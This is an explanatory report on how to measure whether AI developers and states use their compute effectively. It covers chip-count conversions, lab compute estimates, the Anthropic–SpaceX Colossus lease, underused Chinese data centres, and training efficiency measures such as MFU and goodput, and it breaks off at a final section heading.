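# How to measure whether a developer or state can use AI compute and models effectively, not just hold them

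## The difference between holding AI resources and using them

Governments, investors and researchers usually gauge strength in artificial intelligence by counting chips, data centres and models. These counts measure what a company or state holds, but not how effectively it uses them. Two holders with similar resources can get very different results.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI lab, could easily have been using the same amount of computing power in December 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% range 842,000 to 1.717 million) and Meta's lab 996,000 (606,000 to 1.638 million). But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose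 from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Meta was still spending heavily to catch up with the most advanced models.

The comparison is rough, because revenue measures sales, not technical skill, and Meta only began focusing heavily on frontier AI in late 2025, so its lab had had little time to show what it could do. Still, the gap in results is large, and it doesn't show up in the chip counts.

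### Chips, calculation and models

AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at once. The large American developers mainly use Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The unit of the chips' work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the power to do these operations and the operations themselves.

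Since chips differ in speed, adding up a mixed stock takes a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the rule. For each type of chip in the stock:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Every number in the formula except the chip count comes from a specification sheet, so an unused chip counts as much as the same chip in use.

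A model is a large file of numbers called weights. In training, the developer sets the weights by passing huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting them. Inference is running the finished model to produce output each time someone uses it. Both need chips, so developers have to divide their supply between them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Research includes much more than the training run that produces the released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that developers also use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release.

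In this report, possession means holding chips, data centres or model weights, legally or physically, whether or not anyone uses them. Control is the ability to decide what compute is used for, whether it is owned or rented. Exploitation means turning resources an actor holds or can access into results it wants (the word implies no wrongdoing). A conversion is a single step in that process, such as turning chips into calculation or calculation into a model. Latent capacity is what an actor could achieve with its resources after a stated time and effort, rather than what it achieves now.

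### How holding and using come apart

An actor can own chips and not use them. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reports. Microsoft lacked finished buildings with a power supply. Chips also sit unused worldwide because they take time to install. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of those were running; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Epoch doesn't know which lag is right, and the difference between the two estimates is more than double OpenAI's entire fleet.

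An actor can also use chips it doesn't own. Five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and cloud companies own virtually everything that OpenAI and Anthropic run on. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been so short of compute that it aggressively capped its customers' use. In May 2026 it took over the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre belonging to SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI a few months before. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have access to more than 220,000 GPUs within the month, and it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding product the same day. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the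 company that rents it out, so the deal would not change its ownership figures.

The chips were evidently worth a lot to Anthropic, but their value to SpaceX is less clear. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than users of Grok, xAI's model, needed. However, SpaceX was expanding a second site, Colossus 2, at the same time, so the lease doesn't prove that the chips had been idle.

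A developer can also benefit from compute it doesn't control. Microsoft uses some chips to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research, but until 2026 it received 20% of the revenue from them. Whether they count as OpenAI's compute depends on the definition, and Epoch AI estimates that the choice changes the compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%.

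Finally, an actor can have a model's weights without the means to run them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published the weights of its V4-Pro model for anyone to download. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, or parameters, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). At 8 bits each, they take up about 1.6 terabytes, which must fit in the fast memory of many linked chips before the model can answer one question. Serving a large public at a tolerable speed takes far more chips. Even DeepSeek, at the launch in spring 2026, charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for its smaller model and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo News (2026).

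### The steps from chips to results

Six conversions separate a stock of chips from anything a citizen would notice, and each has its own inputs and ways of failing.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of running compute | Chips, buildings, power, rental contracts | Hours of chip time that the actor can direct | Chips wait for power, or somebody else decides their use |
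| Useful calculation | Chip time, software, engineers | Calculation that contributes to a model or an answer | Chips wait for data; runs crash |
| Model quality | Useful calculation, data, algorithms, researchers | Weights with a certain level of ability | Poor data, bad research bets |
| Served output | Weights, chip time | Model output at a stated quality and speed | Demand exceeds the chips available |
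| Results for users | Access to output, the user's own skill | Finished tasks | Users can't draw out what the model can do |
| Results for a country | Successful uses, firms, institutions | Changes in production, science, public services | Use stays confined to a few firms |

Several measures apply to these steps. Fleet utilisation is the share of an actor's chips, or chip-hours, running any job. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the computation a model strictly needs, divided by the computation the chips could do in the same time at their rated speed. Goodput is the share of a training run's elapsed time spent on work kept in the final result. The developer effect is how much better a developer's models score than others trained with the same compute in the same period. Deployment capacity is how much output an actor can serve at once, at a stated quality and speed. On the user's side, elicitation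 means the prompting, tools, extra training and run-time compute that draw out what a model can do. Uplift is how much access to the model changes a given user's success at a task. A country's diffusion capacity is its ability to spread an existing technology through its economy and institutions.

In the early steps the losses multiply. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports, from a person who saw an internal memo, that xAI had around 500,000 GPUs and an MFU of about 11%; a researcher at a rival told the same outlet that most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to get past 40%. Now imagine two developers with 100,000 H100e apiece. One keeps 90% of its chips busy at an MFU of 40%, and so gets the work of 36,000 chips at full rated speed. The other keeps 60% busy at 11% and gets the work of 6,600. If the weaker developer doubles its stock, it reaches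 13,200, still well under half of what its rival gets from the original number. (The shares of busy chips are invented. And a low MFU doesn't mean that the remaining chips stand idle: a chip can be switched on and occupied while doing little that the model needs.)

Beyond some point, a shortfall in one resource acts more like a limit on results. More compute can't make up for bad data, for example. xAI had one of the largest chip stocks in the industry, but Futurism, citing the Financial Times, describes staff there who worried that poor training data had left Grok far behind its competitors in coding. Anthropic had the opposite problem in early 2026, when it had too few chips to meet demand for its model.

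However, a weak step limits only an actor that has to take that step itself. A company with no training cluster can download DeepSeek's weights or pay for access to Claude, and start from the fourth or fifth row of the table. Revenue from served output also pays for more chips, so a weakness in serving today can lead to a shortage of chips next year. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to use their sales revenue to take a larger share of the world's compute.

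### Why governments count chips, and which decisions suffer

Despite these limits, there are decent reasons to count chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large-scale AI is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and only a few firms make them. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. Skill is harder still to observe, since customs records don't show how good a company's engineers are or whether its research teams talk to each other.

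A chip count is also informative because it sets an upper limit on what the hardware can do. No organisation can calculate faster than its chips' rated speed, however skilled its staff. Sastry and colleagues accordingly list estimating actors' current and future capabilities as a possible use of public compute figures. But the upper limit works as an estimate only if different actors lose about the same fraction of that speed in practice, and the gap between 11% and 40% suggests that they don't.

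The difference between holding compute and using it well matters for export controls and for rules based on training compute. Export controls restrict the chips a rival can buy, but how much they hold it back depends on how it uses the chips it has and what it can rent abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can also use offshore clouds. Some rules apply to a model once its training passes a set number of FLOP. In discussions of these thresholds, people often count only the final training run and leave out the experiments that made it worthwhile. A FLOP count also doesn't distinguish computation a developer used well from computation it wasted.

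Estimates of who leads the field have a similar weakness. Epoch AI says the five developers it lists as having the most compute do not necessarily have the best models.

The difference also matters for public spending. In *Computing to win*, an early Atlantic Council piece on the subject, the economist Saurabh Mishra and Nvidia's Keith Strier surveyed forty national AI strategies and found that compute took up 269 of the average strategy's 23,202 words. They wanted governments to measure and plan for compute, but they also recognized that a nation could acquire plenty of it and lack the skills to use it, in which case further spending might bring no public benefit. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* later made effectiveness one of its headings, alongside capacity and resilience.

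### Now, soon and at best

Much of the disagreement about what different actors can do with AI comes from people answering different questions: what an actor does with its resources today, what it could do soon, and what it could do if everything went right. The xAI memo gives a number for each.

At the time of the memo, xAI was getting 11% of the rated speed of its chips. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, set a target of 50% within a few months. Reaching it would have given xAI about four and a half times as much useful calculation without any new chips. The target was above the 40% that most competitors reportedly struggle to pass, but even 40% would have multiplied xAI's output by more than three and a half. Running at 100% would give about nine times the output, but no real training run comes near that.

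An answer about the near term means little unless it states the period it covers and what may change in that time. "Within six months, with its present staff and no new chips" is a different claim from "within six months, if it can rent whatever it likes". DeepSeek's capacity shortage shows how much the period matters. At the launch of V4 in April, the company said throughput would be a problem until the second half of 2026, when Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems would ship in quantity (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). By August, DeepSeek (2026) had moved V4-Pro to general release, with off-peak prices at half the peak rate. This pricing suggests that capacity was still tight at busy hours, though a supplier might charge this way merely to even out its load. Either way, an analyst who took the April shortage for a lasting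 limit would have overlooked the company's own statement that it expected the problem to ease later that year.

Judging present strength by chip count overrates an actor like xAI in early 2026. Treating poor present results as proof that an actor is no competitor or threat ignores what it could do with better engineers or a tenant like Anthropic. A customer choosing a supplier for next week can rely on present performance, but an official deciding whether to allow a chip shipment abroad has to consider how the chips could be used over their whole working life, by whoever ends up with them.

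## How much compute an actor controls and keeps running

Most estimates of AI compute start from chip sales, because chip makers report them. To estimate how much compute each developer uses, an analyst has to adjust sales figures for installation time, electricity supply and rental.

### From a sale to a running chip

Chip makers such as Nvidia record a sale once they have delivered the hardware, which may go to a firm that assembles servers rather than to the cloud company that will run them. Epoch AI says detailed evidence is lacking on how long the chips then take to start running. Its main reference is CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. Epoch allows for a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters.

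Even a short lag matters, because the stock of chips grows so fast. The chips running today are roughly the ones that makers had sold one lag ago, so:

share of chips running = chips sold up to one lag ago ÷ chips sold up to today

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a three-month lag between sale and operation means that 24% of all the compute ever sold isn't running yet, and a six-month lag means 42%. If the stock grew by only half in a year, the same lags would leave 10% and 18% not yet running. A fast-growing buyer will therefore seem to have many idle chips even if it manages its building sites well. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google had about 3.42 million of its 4.98 million H100-equivalents (H100e) running, and Meta had about 1.72 million of its 2.31 million running.

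Assuming the same delay for every chip can also mislead. In an extreme example from Epoch, two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running immediately. If the stock triples every year, 56% of it will be running, but an analyst who assumed a one-year delay for every chip would estimate 33%. Technical faults can also delay the whole industry. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems reportedly waited months because the racks overheated.

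Epoch argues that a lasting shortage of power or buildings would eventually reduce chip sales, since customers won't keep buying chips they can't install. That is reasonable over several years, but in any single year a company could still stockpile chips to secure its future supply.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million chips

OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computers can draw, but not how many chips it uses. Its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, tripled to 0.6 GW over the following year, and had reached roughly 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a method for converting the 2025 figure into H100-equivalents.

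Epoch first considers what the 1.9 GW covers. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and other services, so its total draw is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times what its computers need. Epoch gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the computers alone, partly because counting the whole data centre would give a surprisingly low result of just over 1 million H100e. This is a little circular, since that result is what Epoch is trying to estimate. After allowing for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure, Epoch arrives at 1,950 megawatts (90% range 1,441 to 2,291).

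Working out which chips used that power is harder. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents them on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for the installation lag. It divides that capacity according to each chip type's share of the total power. If Nvidia sold a million chips drawing 1,500 watts each and a million drawing 1,000 watts each, Epoch would assign 60 of every 100 megawatts OpenAI added to the 1,500-watt chips.

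The mix of chips makes a big difference to how much compute a megawatt supports. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, uses about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports around 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 with GB200s. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would have come to 1.34 million H100e if it had used only H100s, and 2.36 million if it had used only GB200s. Epoch's mix gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the range comes from running the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its plausible values.

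Epoch then checks the answer against OpenAI's cloud bills. The principle is simple:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch uses the same formula for Anthropic at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, $3.58 billion a year pays for about 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI, Epoch starts from reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 and works out how fast the company was spending by the end of each year. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025 (1.14 to 2.41 million), very close to the power-based figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000.

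The two estimates agree for 2025, which is good evidence because the power figure comes from OpenAI and the spending figure from press reports. However, both methods estimate the capacity OpenAI had rented and could use. Epoch doesn't model how much of it was in use, and notes that rented chips may sometimes sit idle.

### How much of the world's compute the leading laboratories use

The evidence for the other large American developers is more uneven. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025:

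| Developer | H100e available, in millions (90% range) | Main evidence | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Its own power figures | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's chip stock and a rough guess at the laboratory's share | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power | Amazon, Google |
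| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chip purchases and a rough guess at the laboratory's share | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | SpaceX's statements about its sites | SpaceX |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI because most of its chips were at two sites that SpaceX has described publicly. For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the main difficulty is working out how much of the parent company's compute the laboratory gets. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and doesn't say how it divides them. Epoch estimates that the laboratory gets between a third and four-fifths of Meta's running chips, but says this range is rough.

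Anthropic's figure comes from a competitor's memo to its own investors, so it needs outside support. The memo put Anthropic's power at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Estimates for individual sites provide a better check. Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere. A total of around a million H100e is therefore plausible, even if the memo's figure was exaggerated.

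The middle estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of world compute if 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and about half if 12 million were. In May 2026, Epoch AI similarly estimated that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15% of the world's running compute and that all five together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, and models for images, biology or robotics.

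These shares go out of date quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend nearly as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025.

### Colossus 1 changes hands

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, so their control over compute depends on the terms of their contracts. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 from SpaceX shows how quickly control can pass from one developer to another without the chips moving.

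Anthropic announced the lease on 6 May 2026. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), published the same day, lists the site's GPUs as a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s. Epoch AI puts the site's compute at about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic therefore gained compute equal to nearly a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025, and a direct competitor lost the use of that compute.

Neither announcement gave the price or the length of the lease. Two weeks later SpaceX filed a prospectus for its stock market listing. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, the deal also covered capacity at the newer Colossus 2, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that the prospectus put the total at about 325,000 GPUs.

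At those rates, Anthropic pays around $5.30 per GPU per hour. Epoch's model uses survey prices from August 2025, which were $1.30 per hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. Prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and the lease also includes storage and networking, but Anthropic probably still paid well above the usual rate. It had good reason to pay more, because it had planned for tenfold growth and then saw revenue and usage rise at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

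According to the prospectus, as quoted by Tesla Mag, SpaceX rented out the chips to make money from unused computing capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Both accounts could be true, because a site that works badly as part of a larger network may suit a tenant that can run it separately. xAI's 11% MFU doesn't show how many chips it could do without, though Miami Herald (2026) takes the figure as a sign of surplus chips.

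The terms soon changed. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic's stock market filing shows payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Under the original terms, either side could have ended the deal by early November 2026. Under the new terms, neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic can therefore count on the chips until early April 2027 under the first agreement and the end of May 2027 under the second, even though the contracts run to 2029. SpaceX seems to value the option of taking the chips back, since Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had requested the short term.

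An estimate of either company's compute now needs a date and an assumption about whether leases will be renewed. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX's two Colossus sites held around 1.4 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, with about 1.1 million left for its own laboratory. The 1.1 million still includes 110,000 GPUs that SpaceX is due to start leasing to Google in October.

### Measuring how many chips are busy

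These estimates do not cover fleet utilisation, which is the share of chip-hours spent running any job. Its value depends on which chips the analyst counts. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips installed for a 720-hour month and its jobs occupy 540,000 chip-hours. Its utilisation is 75%. If the analyst also counts another 500 chips that are still in boxes, the figure drops to 50%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how well the company schedules its work and the second measures how well it uses all the chips it has bought.

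In practice, people use "utilisation" even more loosely. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), lists five meanings used in the industry: the share of rack space with equipment in it, the share of machines switched on, the load on the chips, the training work left after delays and failures, and the share of capacity that earns money. To show how far these can differ, it describes a centre in western China with room for about a thousand chips. Equipment filled less than 50% of the racks, and the installed servers were less than 30% busy, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use.

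Higher fleet utilisation isn't always better, because a cloud company needs spare chips for busy hours and breakdowns, and a laboratory can keep every chip occupied with experiments that lead nowhere. It is most useful for finding out whether an actor could do more without buying anything.

Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills, puts GPU use in ordinary businesses' clusters at 5%. The company benefits when potential customers look wasteful, but a low figure is believable for many businesses. A firm may keep a GPU on all day for an internal tool that staff use a few times an hour, because restarting it each time would make them wait.

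This is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. A frontier laboratory has many more jobs to run and can switch chips to research when customers are asleep. Anthropic was short of compute in early 2026, and it would hardly have paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month if most of its own chips had been free. We can't calculate a percentage for Anthropic's fleet from this, but 5% is very hard to believe.

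### Idle data centres in China

The best-known claims about unused compute concern China, but people cite several different numbers as if they measured the same thing. The most dramatic claim is that up to 80% of the country's data centres may be idle. Guancha traces this claim's recent spread to *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a JPMorgan report that repeated an existing estimate. Guancha objects that the figure covers all data centres, including those for ordinary web hosting and cloud storage, so it doesn't measure how many AI chips are idle.

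The 20% utilisation claim covers only some data centres, not China as a whole. Guancha attributes it to sources who spoke to Reuters and estimated 20 to 30% for those centres. The server maker Inspur gives a national average of about 30% for AI centres. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports a national count by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, which found that 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours of AI compute on offer in 2025 were used, or 36.8%.

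The CAICT number is the best of these because it has a stated year and a clear ratio. But it probably covers only part of the national stock, and it may well miss the private fleets of the largest technology companies. Its 3.8 billion chip-hours equal about 430,000 chips running all year, while Huxiu reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can make around 2.6 million AI chips a year.

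Those companies say they have no spare capacity. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly any cards in its cloud servers were idle, according to Huxiu. He had an interest in saying so, since it helps justify heavy spending, but other reports also describe the best chips as scarce. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced capacity in July alongside unused chips of low and middling quality. In November, Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quoted an industry executive saying that surplus and shortage existed at the same time.

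Demand has grown. A spokesperson for China's statistics bureau said in July 2026 that the country was using several hundred trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a day, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The 87.9% is a forecast, partly from the server seller Inspur, that computing power will grow, not that anyone will use it. Inspur's estimate of 30% utilisation was circulating by early July and CAICT's covers 2025, so neither can show whether the weaker centres filled up later in 2026. The reports from July and November suggest that many hadn't.

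In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) go further and call the belief that China's data centers are empty "lazy". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 sites with over 24 GW of capacity and found that one technology company leases about a fifth of that capacity. This is good evidence against the idea that most of the buildings lack tenants, but weaker evidence that they are full of chips, because a company can lease a hall long before filling it.

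Some of the empty data-centre space may result from a chip shortage. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were in short supply (World Journal, *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*). The bank also estimated that Chinese AI chips deliver only 10 to 30% as much computing power per watt as imported ones. Converting China's 24 GW into H100e at OpenAI's rate would therefore give far too high a number.

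The weaker centres have struggled for years. In 2024, Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* relayed Chinese reports of idle servers and closed sites. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* described a collapse in GPU rentals, as well as data centres that were outdated before they fully opened.

Much of the blame falls on how local governments decided what to build. Huxiu explains that they judged projects by money invested, racks installed and peak computing power, while the companies that might rent the chips cared about hours of use and the cost of running a model. An official could therefore meet every target by building a centre that nobody wanted. In 2024 there were 458 tenders for AI computing projects, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity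 isn't enough* also blames competition between governments and speculative building under a national programme that puts data centres in the west, where power is cheap.

Remote locations cause part of the problem, but they can't explain all of it. Ulanqab, an inland city in Inner Mongolia, has still attracted some of the largest technology companies because it offers cheap electricity and is fairly close to Beijing. By June 2026 it had about 12.5 GW of operating and planned capacity, some of which had not been built.

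The small sites are also hard to combine because they use different chips, which need different software. An operator can't easily join ten half-empty centres and sell them as one large cluster. Liang also points to poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. The central government seems to have noticed the problem. Its new five-year plan refers to "computing power" where the previous one referred to data centres, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees this as a sign that building more is no longer the only aim.

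China's largest technology companies are looking for compute abroad. Huxiu estimates that China needs at least 4.2 million domestic AI chips a year, far more than SMIC can make. It puts total investment in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor at $49 billion, about a third of it Chinese-backed. A count of chips inside China would therefore leave out some of the compute that its most capable companies control, and include chips in local centres that those companies don't want to use.

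## How much useful calculation running chips deliver

A chip can be busy all month and still do only a fraction of the arithmetic that its rated speed allows. It may spend much of the time waiting for data, and a crash can wipe out hours of completed work. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) measures how fast a job does useful calculation while it runs, and goodput measures how much of the running time produces work that isn't lost. Some developers publish both for their big training runs, but developers whose runs went badly have little reason to.

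### From tokens to MFU

Each token of training text costs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so another 4 FLOP. That is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts training at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Inference has no backward pass, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, counts 2. The measure then compares this arithmetic with the rated peak of the chips:

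MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × rated peak FLOP per second of one chip)

Suppose 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model at a million tokens per second. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion FLOP, so the cluster does 420 quadrillion useful FLOP per second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives an H100's rated peak on 16-bit numbers as 989.4 trillion FLOP per second. The cluster's rated peak is therefore 989 quadrillion FLOP per second, and its MFU is 420 / 989, or 42%.

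Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the arithmetic that the model needs. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them later. If they recalculate everything, the chips do about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but only 6 count toward MFU.

An outsider can sometimes estimate MFU without seeing the hardware. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out, the calculation needs only the model's design, its measured speed and a specification sheet.

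### What a busy chip waits for

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, has unusually detailed measurements of how much time this takes. The institute's team gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro further training on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In the profile the team used to find bottlenecks, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Almost half of that communication time was spent combining partial results, either from chips sharing the same layer of the model or from chips holding separate copies of it. More than a third was spent passing results between groups of chips that held successive layers.

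Splitting a model by layers works like an assembly line. The last group of chips has nothing to do until the first batch of text reaches it, and the first group runs out of work before the last one finishes. With p groups and n small batches, the idle share of the time is:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

With eight groups and 16 batches, the loss is 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%. Huawei had nearly the same loss, 30.45%, when it trained the model in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) on 8,192 Ascend chips. It cut this to 6.8% by giving each group several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one, so that work reached every group sooner.

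The formula also helps explain why large clusters are harder to use well. A developer can put only a limited amount of text into one training step, so if it adds chips by adding more copies of the model, each copy gets fewer batches. Going from 16 batches per copy to 8 raises the idle share from 30% to 47%. The chips' location in the building also matters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion.

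Chips also lose time waiting for data from their own memory. In the T-Rex profile, the operation that took the most time accounted for 16.9% of the calculation time, but the units doing its arithmetic were active for less than a tenth of that. Most of the remaining time went on moving data. A standard monitoring tool may still show such a chip as fully occupied, since GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU falls.

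All the chips usually have to finish a training step before any can start the next, so one slow machine or network link can hold back thousands of chips. These slowdowns can persist even when nothing has broken. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### Failures, restarts and goodput

A large cluster has so many parts that failures are frequent even when each part rarely fails. *MCCL* gives the example of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one will fail roughly every 26 minutes. In ordinary distributed training, a single failure can stop the whole job.

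Restarting takes a while because the operator's software has to detect the failure, replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and the state of its training) and repeat any training steps done since it was saved. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that Nvidia's communication software by default waits ten minutes for an unresponsive chip before timing out, and that reconnecting 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds. Saving checkpoints more often leaves fewer steps to repeat, but each save takes time because the files are huge.

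Reflection AI, which publishes the weights of its models, uses goodput in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) to show what share of the elapsed time went on steps it kept. Other engineers use the effective training time ratio (ETTR), which *LayerCheck* (2026) gives as:

ETTR = training time ÷ (training time + checkpoint time + recovery time)

Goodput and ETTR can differ when a crash destroys finished training steps. Goodput always leaves out the time spent on those steps, whereas ETTR leaves it out only if the analyst counts it as recovery time.

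Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Automatic recovery still kept effective training time above 90%. While training was running, Meta used 38 to 43% of its chips' rated speed for the model's calculations, a measure called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). After accounting for lost time, it got somewhat more than a third of the rated speed over the whole period.

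The number of failures says little about the time lost. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, one every three or four minutes, and still reported an ETTR of 97%. (ByteDance has also reported an MFU of 55.2%, but for a different system on 12,288 GPUs, so multiplying the two figures would describe a run that never happened.)

Operators can do a lot to reduce these losses, though they may not find the causes until they run at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a run on 63 servers with 504 GPUs, in which three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators had to exclude a machine from a job. The same cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared only at around 60 servers and not in tests on two to four. A developer that has trained only on small clusters therefore has weak evidence of what it could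 do with a large one.

### Following one run from start to finish

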